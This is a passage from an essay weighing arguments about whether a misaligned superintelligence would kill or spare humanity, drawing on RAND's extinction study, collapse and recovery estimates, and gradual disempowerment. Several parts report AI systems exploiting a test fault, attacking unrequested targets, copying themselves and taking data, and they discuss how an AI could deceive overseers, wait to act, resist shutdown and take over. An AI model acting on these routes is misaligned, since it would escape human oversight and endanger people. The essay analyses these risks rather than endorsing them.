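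Most of the disagreement is about the first row, the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts this at 85%, and the chance that such a motive would fail at 20%. Multiplying 85% by the 80% chance that it would succeed gives a 68%, or roughly 70%, chance that the motive would keep people alive. He then adds a little because the motive might be strong, or the AI might not want rapid growth, which leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people. The reader who imagined the stars puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% gives 12%, which makes mass death the likely result.

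Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". In the discussion of Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, but he later lowered it to about 20%. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%.

Greenblatt doesn't think the exact number should change what anyone does, since people who survived would still have lost their say in the future. Soares says he hasn't thought much about whether people might end up in an alien zoo, because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. If so, anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should have good grounds for thinking death is that likely.

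### Yudkowsky's billionaire

Yudkowsky's 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies to people who expect a superintelligence to leave us alone because the solar system has plenty of room. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that alone won't make him do it. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could buy fewer than three billion things, and there are many more possible things to buy than that.

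This is a good answer to the argument from room but not to Christiano, and Yudkowsky doesn't quite present it as an answer to him. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano claims that the AI probably would want, at least a little, to let people live. Both accept that a wholly indifferent AI with all the power would kill people in the course of its other business, but they disagree about how likely that indifference is.

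Yudkowsky also explains why he expects a superintelligence to want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems. His example is OpenAI's o1, which in 2024 had to break into a computer program as a security exercise. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 searched the network, found a second fault that let it control the test machinery, and started the program itself with an instruction to hand over the answer.

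The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed the same persistence two years later. But an agent can persist at a task and still have a minor concern that doesn't interfere with it. The research agent that wrote about ethics before taking hospital data would have had to give up the data to act on its worry. A superintelligence would have to give up much less to spare humanity. If that agent's worry was real, an AI with the same priorities might protect people when doing so barely hindered its task, but harm them otherwise.

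### Caring in the right way

Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky suppose for the sake of argument that an AI does spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They then list ways for this to go wrong:

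- The AI grants every wish, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed.
- It enforces the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It decides that nematodes count as people too, and builds a paradise for worms, since there are far more of them.
- It stores everyone as software on a lonely cluster of computers, where the first person to master the system becomes dictator for good.

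The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Many humans want to preserve nature, but they might well eliminate the parasites that eat other animals alive if they had the power. An AI that was fond of humanity might similarly want to change some things about people.

Christiano finds this unconvincing. He argues that if you try to help some creatures and they hate how you are doing it, you would naturally try something else, and you don't need a complete theory of their welfare to notice that they don't want to be killed. He also points out that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, care a little about weaker creatures, and that language models learn from what humans write. Soares answers that human kindness may depend on accidents of our history, and that even well-meaning helpers can ruin someone by granting their wishes too early.

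Soares said the exchange had made him think it more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. (Greenblatt counts changing someone into an extremely different person without their consent as a death, so he might count this outcome as death too.) Christiano has the stronger argument about bare survival, because not killing people is a much easier target than giving them a good future. Soares's doubts about whether the survivors would have lives they wanted are harder to dismiss.

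### Trade

An AI that didn't care about people might still let them live if it found them useful. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| Time needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
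| 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. With trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania can make 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, so both countries get what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania five. This works because making one fewer hot dog gives Freedonia time to make 2.25 more buns, but gives Sylvania time to make only 1.5.

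The calculation takes for granted that the Sylvanians will go on existing. It compares trading with them to leaving them alone, and doesn't consider what Freedonia could do with Sylvania's land if nobody lived there. Let w be what the AI gains by trading with a person, r what it could produce with the land and energy that keep that person alive, and c the cost of taking them by force. It does better to trade only if

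w > r − c

Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that a person's work would be worth something to the AI, but we can't infer from it how much the AI could get from the resources that person uses. If the work is worth 5 a day to the AI, and solar panels on the same farmland would bring in 50, the AI gains by taking the land as long as doing so costs it less than 45 a day. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, although a horse could still pull a cart. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them, so, as Soares says, we are back to the question of whether the AI would care about us.

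Katja Grace (2023) disputes a common argument for pessimism, that an AI wouldn't trade with us just as we don't trade with ants. She estimated that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes, mend cracks and spy on people. We don't hire them because we can't explain the job to them or make a deal they would remember. An AI could talk to us. Even a creature with no skills can offer something if it understands language, since it can agree to get out of the way. If ants understood us, we could get them to leave the kitchen by putting honey in the garden, which would be cheaper than poison.

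Grace is right that being weak is different from being useless. But she concedes that ants can do many things we can't, and that people may eventually no longer be able to do many things AI can't. After that, the most valuable thing humanity could offer might be to give up the Earth's land and sunlight, which people need to survive. Soares expects the AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment. Trade could keep people safe for as long as their work was worth more to the AI than their land, which might be years or only a few weeks.

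### Deterrence

Svarc compares AI systems with nation-states. States put the interests of some people above those of others, plan for the long term and keep armies even when nobody is threatening them. They often come into conflict, yet few people infer from this alone that states will destroy humanity. Anyone who predicted that would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of a certain kind of leader. Svarc thinks that people who predict destruction by AI should also have to describe a mechanism.

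Cappelen and colleagues reply that states keep the peace mostly by deterrence, because each worries about the damage the others could do. Deterrence requires roughly comparable power, so they doubt that humanity could deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also find the example of states less reassuring than Svarc does, since over the few thousand years they consider, states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too.

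Their reply is hard to rebut if the AI has already won, because people can't deter an AI they can't hurt. Deterrence is more useful beforehand, when an AI might still lose. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues similarly that particularly evil people mostly do nothing very objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Grace expects self-interest to restrain more capable agents less, but still to some extent. States also sometimes spare weak neighbours that couldn't fight back. If they do so because they give some weight to foreigners' lives, the analogy supports deterrence less than it supports the argument that an AI might spare people out of kindness because doing so would take few of its resources.

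### Many AIs instead of one

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that if there were many superintelligent AIs, the ones aligned with human interests might hold back the rest, so humanity might not have to deter them itself. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way for humanity to survive and offer a simple model of it, with numbers that are only illustrative.

Suppose each superintelligence has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of surviving and getting everything, and a 70% chance of getting nothing. If there are a great many, about 30% of them will be aligned. Assuming the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones will get about 30% of all resources and use them for people's benefit. The average share is 30% either way, but humanity is certain to survive in the second case, so anyone averse to risk should prefer it. If the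 value of resources grows with their square root, and having everything is worth 1, then a certain 30% is worth about 0.55, while a 30% chance of everything is worth 0.30.

Cappelen and his co-authors give three ways in which the model could break down:

- The AIs might fight. If one of them takes everything, and all are equally likely to win, the chance that the winner is aligned is back to 30%, and people still have to live through the war.
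- Destroying humanity might be easy even with aligned AIs on guard. With ten AIs, seven of them misaligned, and a 20% chance that any given one of the seven finds a way, people survive with probability 0.8^7, or about 21%. That is worse than relying on a single AI.
- Aligned AIs might be weaker, because being careful has a cost. If each has half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, their combined share falls from 30% to about 18%.

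The model also assumes that each AI turns out well or badly independently of the others. Companies train their AIs with similar methods and on similar text, so a flaw in one may well be present in all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 30% chance that every AI is aligned and a 70% chance that none is, so having many of them doesn't improve our chances.

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AIs. Society as a whole gains almost nothing from expanding a few days sooner, but one side in a war may gain a great deal. Soares expects a single AI to get so far ahead of the others that any such war would be short. The model with many AIs therefore applies mainly if Christiano is right, and in that case its assumption of peaceful bargaining is the part most likely to fail.

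### Legal rights for AI

Some legal scholars and philosophers want to make peace the better choice before anyone has taken control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and human-level AIs with conflicting goals would face a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Here is an example with invented payoffs, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

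| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the humans don't attack, the AI gets a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If they do attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

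Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the private-law rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both. Suppose this raises the payoff from mutual peace in the table from 3 to 5. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace now does better by keeping it too, because it would get only 4 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think that a bare right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one many animals have, would have little effect. That makes sense in this version of the game, since such a right gives neither side anything to gain from the other.

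Even with the higher payoff, an AI that expects humans to attack should attack first. Contracts work only if each side believes the other will honour them, and an AI might wonder whether a parliament would repeal its rights as soon as that became convenient. William MacAskill has recommended building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with AIs. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, he also said developers should pay AIs for their work and train them to be very averse to risk. Together, these measures would leave a cautious AI with a secure income and little reason to risk it by rebelling.

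One objection to giving AIs rights is that they might make it illegal to switch off an AI that had become dangerous. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and that courts have long balanced them. It distinguishes a temporary off-switch from a permanent kill-switch, and defends only the off-switch as compatible with the proposed rights. An AI that expected to be switched on again would have less reason to resist. But it would have to trust the people holding the switch, and they would have to resist the temptation to leave a troublesome system off.

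A more serious objection is that the bargain fails if the AI becomes strong enough, for the same reason that comparative advantage does. If it can win a war at no risk, its payoff from attacking may rise from 4 to 10, while the goods and services that people can sell it become less valuable. *Against Coercion* (2026) nevertheless extends the idea to superintelligence, proposing that each AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computers it needs. It argues that a superintelligence with these rights would stay loyal because they would protect it from other AIs as well as from humans.

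That gives AIs a reason to want a stable legal order, but not necessarily one that includes us. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* compared competing AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else. Those powers could respect one another's property, and they often ended their wars with treaties that divided up land belonging to people who had no say in the negotiations.

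## Whether AI could physically kill everyone or bring civilisation down

An AI that had already defeated humanity could kill people slowly by taking over their land, but one that had not would have to act while people still ran the power stations and could fight back. Whether it could succeed depends on practical matters, such as how many people live in remote places, how hard weapons are to make and how long a data centre keeps working without staff. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank best known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined these matters in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

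### RAND's three cases

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes the study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Then they tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

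RAND's researchers began with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause one. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. But even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

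They were less sure about engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He still calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because he thinks people or AI systems could probably design a pathogen that is close to 100% lethal. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. In the report, which is more guarded than his article, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

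The last case was deliberate heating of the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a mass of these gases smaller than that of the plastic people make each year would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute. This is the clearest physical route to extinction, though AI seems to matter less here than in the other cases.

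In all three cases, RAND concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice what is happening;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the potent gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research. His case against a shutdown depends on how he weighs AI's benefits against a small chance of extinction, which the physical analysis doesn't settle.

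The requirement that the AI aim at extinction is the most doubtful of the four. RAND argues that nobody could heat the planet to that degree by accident, because they would have to hide what they were doing from human observers. That is true while people are in charge, which is the situation RAND's list covers. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose factories and power stations heat the planet as a by-product, after people have lost the power to stop it. That AI would not need to hide anything or want anyone dead.

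### The obstacles

Killing the last few people would be much harder than killing most people. Once a pandemic was plainly threatening the species, islands and remote villages would turn strangers away, and the AI would have to find and attack each one separately. It would have to do this after most of the people who kept its machines running had died. RAND's researchers think that by then the infrastructure AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down".

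Making the weapons would be difficult too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had apocalyptic beliefs, plenty of money and several trained scientists. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently harmed nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. An AI might give such a group better advice, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work competently and produce the weapon in quantity.

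All of this takes time, and people can use that time to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The first term on the right is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and the second is people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how close we are to disaster. The paper also points out that a growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have margin left.

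They more usefully suggest breaking the argument for extinction into steps. A dangerous process must have real effects, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and become a catastrophe for civilisation. Then it must defeat attempts to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, an AI breaking into an electricity company would be good evidence about the early steps, but almost none about whether anyone would be alive ten years later somewhere as remote as New Zealand.

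An AI planning an attack would also have to decide when to act. If it attacked soon, it would probably lose the industry it needed along with the people who run it, but waiting until machines could run everything would give people more time to discover the plan.

### Ways round the obstacles

An AI that couldn't do physical work itself could hire people with stolen or earned money, deceive them about what they were making, or find some who shared its aims. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, humans oversee and carry out the attack in RAND's pathogen scenario. Human helpers would enable an AI to start an attack but not to finish killing everyone, since they would be dying too, and at least some of them would presumably stop cooperating when they saw why.

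Robots would be a better answer. Other researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots might one day be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They still expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and think existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. Another RAND project used a scenario in which an AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The scenario assumes this control, so it is useful for planning but explains little about how an AI would gain it.

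Automated laboratories also make laboratory work less of an obstacle. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of harmless protein-making reactions, which a robotic laboratory carried out, though people still handled the supplies. The owners of such a laboratory can refuse orders, which gives them a chance to stop dangerous work.

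None of these replies gives an AI much chance of surviving without people in 2026. But they suggest that its dependence on people, which looks like the most solid obstacle today, will shrink as companies automate more work. An AI could wait for this without appearing to, because its owners would be building the robots for their own reasons and would be pleased with how well it ran them.

Critics of the RAND study also argue that an AI could take control long before it could kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand. Conquerors usually only need to show that resistance is hopeless. An AI in control could take centuries to cause extinction, if it wanted extinction at all, so the difficulty of reaching every island in a few months would no longer matter. This is a strong objection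 to using RAND's results as a measure of the total danger from AI, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong about a sudden attack or explain how the AI would force a surrender.

### Means nobody has thought of

RAND considered only methods that people already know about. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use novel technology, such as nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules), but his team didn't study that. A superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can be confident that you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you.

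The chess comparison shows that it can be rational to predict a defeat without describing how it will happen. But we can predict the result in chess because we know that a much better player nearly always has a way to win from the opening position. A grandmaster left with only a king cannot win, and a careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any machine. Before using the comparison, we need to know whether killing everyone is more like chess or noughts and crosses, which is what RAND was trying to find out.

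History gives the reply some better support. In 1900, nobody would have listed nuclear fission as a way to destroy a city. Even so, the first atomic bombs took about three years, more than 100,000 workers and the backing of one of the world's largest economies. The method was new, but it needed factories, materials and time, as earlier weapons had. An unknown method might avoid the particular difficulties of pathogens but still have those needs.

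The possibility that a superintelligence would find a method we haven't thought of is a real reason not to be certain that we are safe, since ruling out three methods, or thirty, cannot show that there isn't another. But it gives little support to the claim that extinction is likely, because it would sound just as convincing whatever RAND had found about warheads and farmland. A defender could improve the argument by saying which obstacle the unknown method would remove. A superintelligence could fairly plausibly design much better robots, for example, which would deal with its dependence on human maintenance, but it is harder to believe that it could quickly build a million of them in secret.

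### What AI systems can do now

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. The Safety Report came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face and the most capable models of 2026, so its assessment may not apply to the newest systems.

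The best evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they had 153 novices attempt biology tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A pooled estimate found that novices did about 1.4 times as well with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made them slightly worse or more than twice as good.

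Over 90% of both groups failed, which supports the critics who say laboratory work is hard. But the models were from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist. The trial is also weak evidence of how much AI could help experts. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Gulf News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research that might have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The company acknowledged that the same research could help develop vaccines, so refusing such requests can also hinder useful work.

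Cyber capability has advanced faster. On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Companies set these thresholds and mostly decide for themselves whether their models have reached them, but they have little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges them to restrict their own products.

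The Institute has also tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers, which would make them much harder to switch off. It reported in December 2025 that success rates on these tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% for the best models. It thought an attempt under real conditions would probably fail, and it had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously. The trend is worrying, and the models have improved since. But an AI that copied itself to other computers would still depend on power stations for electricity.

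This evidence is much stronger on what AI can do through software than on what it can do physically. Present systems can do serious damage through computers, but nobody has shown that they can carry out even one of RAND's extinction scenarios. To do that, they would mostly need robots, factories and more time.

### How much damage a collapse would take

Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that the death of everyone would be a much greater tragedy than the death of even 99% of people. Parfit's reason was that it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive now will see less of a difference.

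Luisa Rodriguez defines civilisational collapse as the failure of almost all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government. The definition excludes widespread disruptions that are short. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world, but most services were back within days.

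Nobody knows how many deaths it would take to cause a collapse in this sense. One expert told Rodriguez that some of his colleagues expect the economy to fail if 40% of people die or stop working. Others think civilisation would probably collapse if half of humanity or even fewer people died, because modern systems depend heavily on each other. In one experiment she cites, volunteers ran simulated power companies that supplied ten cities. Those who could move spare electricity between cities kept smaller reserves and were 35 times more likely to suffer a total failure.

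Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse if half the population died but buildings, roads and the climate were intact, since four billion people would remain. A commenter on her study was more confident, pointing out that the survivors would need half as much food and could farm the best half of the land. History is mildly encouraging, since the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and European civilisation did not collapse.

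An AI might directly attack the systems civilisation depends on, and the number of deaths would then be a poor measure of how close a collapse is. According to Gulf News, Dario Amodei warned in September that large numbers of AI agents working together might soon be able to seize control of the internet through a network of infected machines, which could cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts consider this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Damage on that scale would also be far too small to cause a collapse. A more plausible route would be to damage equipment that takes years to replace and repeatedly attack the repairs, though it is unknown whether AI could do this in every country at once. Collapse is still a more realistic fear than extinction, because causing it would be easier than finding every survivor.

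### From collapse to extinction

Rodriguez then asked whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She thinks extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if 50% of people died and the infrastructure survived, very unlikely if 90% died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

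One reason is that survivors would have what she calls a grace period. In the mildest case, food in shops and warehouses would keep a reduced population alive for one to ten years while people learned to farm. One to two billion people already live by small-scale farming. She takes seriously the evidence that ignorance can kill, such as the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more men died in the Arctic, where Inuit lived successfully. But humanity would die out only if nearly everyone failed in the same way.

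Her other reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups. If each of n groups independently has a probability p of dying out, the probability that they all do is pⁿ.

| Survivors | Groups | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that they all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 800 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 800,000 | 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 800,000 | 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
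| 800,000 | 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 90% the highest reasonable figure for a group of 10,000. She warns that the method underestimates the risk if a single threat, such as a nuclear winter, can endanger many groups at once.

A hostile or indifferent AI that survived the collapse would be exactly that kind of threat. Suppose there is a probability q that it is still working and able to reach everyone. The chance of extinction becomes

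q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With 80 groups, a 90% chance of failure for each and a q of only 10%, the chance that every group fails is just over 10%, and almost all of it comes from the AI rather than from droughts or bad harvests. RAND's requirement that an AI be able to operate without people is therefore crucial. Rodriguez's reassuring numbers apply if the AI needs human industry, because the collapse would then shut it down, but they are close to irrelevant if it doesn't.

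According to The Sociable, RAND also notes that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Rodriguez deliberately left the risk of a second catastrophe out of her estimates.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

A collapse would count as an existential catastrophe if people never recovered from it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the return of today's institutions or technology. A world of prosperous farming towns might therefore count as a recovery, even without the ability to make microchips.

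*How long until recovery after collapse?*, a literature review by Jehn, divides the path from hunting and gathering to industry into three stages. Historically, the first took about 500 to 2,000 years, the second about 2,500, and the third about 500. Jehn roughly estimates that a complete recovery would take 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept libraries, tools and farm animals would start much further along, but earlier generations might have used up the coal that was easiest to reach.

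In a companion study, Rodriguez says extreme, long-lasting climate change is probably the biggest threat to recovery. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and if farming stayed difficult throughout, humanity might not recover for millennia. The potent gases in RAND's study could presumably have a similar effect in quantities too small to cause extinction.

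That study draws heavily on conversations with Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, who wrote a chapter on the subject for the book *How Worlds Collapse*. Belfield thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's. For example, a few warlords who controlled the surviving farmland could shape what followed for centuries.

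People can improve the odds of recovery in advance. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models recovery using the fraction of a civilisation's knowledge and resources that survives and the delay before rebuilding starts. Stored manuals on farming, medicine and power generation would raise the surviving fraction, as would seed collections like the one in Svalbard, which holds more than a million samples. These precautions would help after almost any disaster, but they would help least if an AI were still running and planned to use the land itself.

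## Whether civilisation could be lost gradually without a hostile AI

RAND's researchers looked for ways an AI could deliberately kill everyone, but civilisation might also fail without anyone intending it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), later published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that harms most people call social, such as lost jobs, mass surveillance and fraud, could together weaken a society until some shock made it collapse permanently.

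People concerned with AI's social harms and people concerned with existential risk usually treat the two as separate problems. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh calls this kind of separation "epistemically unsound" because the social harms could lead to the catastrophe.

She distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A decisive risk is that one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a paper clip maximiser, causes an existential catastrophe. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that wear down society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

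To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a society can withstand a shock of up to 100 units. Each year, harms from AI lower that limit by 8 and repairs raise it by 5. After 20 years the limit is 40, so a shock of 50, which would have done no lasting damage at the start, now causes a collapse. The 20 years of decline mattered as much as the shock, though most people would blame the shock.

### A cascade in 2040

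Kasirzadeh calls her example the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In her scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life by 2040. Deepfakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

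Each of these problems is survivable by itself. Then they combine:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which automated trading had already made unstable, collapse.
3. People protest and riot. Years of disinformation have left them so distrustful that nobody can easily restore order.
4. AI systems make more mistakes in the chaos, and the hospitals and communication networks that rely on them begin to fail.
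5. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The scenario doesn't require any AI to want power, and it explains well how one failure could lead to another. But it is an odd illustration of Kasirzadeh's theory, in which a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. The attack in the scenario blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the years of erosion.

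She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by saying that the modern world is much more closely connected. Covid, for example, started in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That shows how fast disruption can spread, but not that it would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. Rodriguez's estimates also suggest that a collapse would probably not lead to extinction.

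Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more basic objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is that scenarios like this contain only feedback that makes things worse. In the invented example, people who noticed the damage could raise repairs from 5 to 8 a year, and the limit would then never fall. He is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and says that the capacity for self-correction wears down over time. But she describes little effective organised response before the power goes out.

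### States that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose power gradually, without any shock. Governments and companies treat people tolerably in part because they depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both need people to go along with what they do. If AI systems do the work, earn the taxable profits and keep order, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, even though nobody has turned against them.

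This example compares a country whose government gets most of its money from taxes on wages with the same country after AI has taken over most of the work. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 70 | 15 |
| Tax from companies | 30 | 285 |
| Wage tax lost if half of all workers strike | 35 | 7.5 |
| Extra wage tax if schools costing 10 raise wages by a fifth | 14 | 3 |

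Before the change, a strike is an emergency for the treasury, and the schools bring in more money than they cost. Afterwards, a strike costs the government only 2.5% of its revenue, and the schools lose money. A finance minister with no ill will towards anyone could then close the schools for financial reasons alone.

However, the second government is three times as rich. The schools would take about 3% of its revenue instead of 10%, so it could easily keep them. The result depends on whether anyone in charge wants to, as it would with a superintelligence that could spare humanity while giving up little. People in this country can still vote for a government that wants to keep the schools.

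Kulveit and his co-authors expect losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another, which could make voting less effective. People without wages have less money to spend on political campaigns. If AI produces most of what they read and watch, it also influences what they want. Officials who rely on AI to draft and interpret laws may eventually approve decisions they don't understand. A government with armed police drones would also no longer depend on officers or soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

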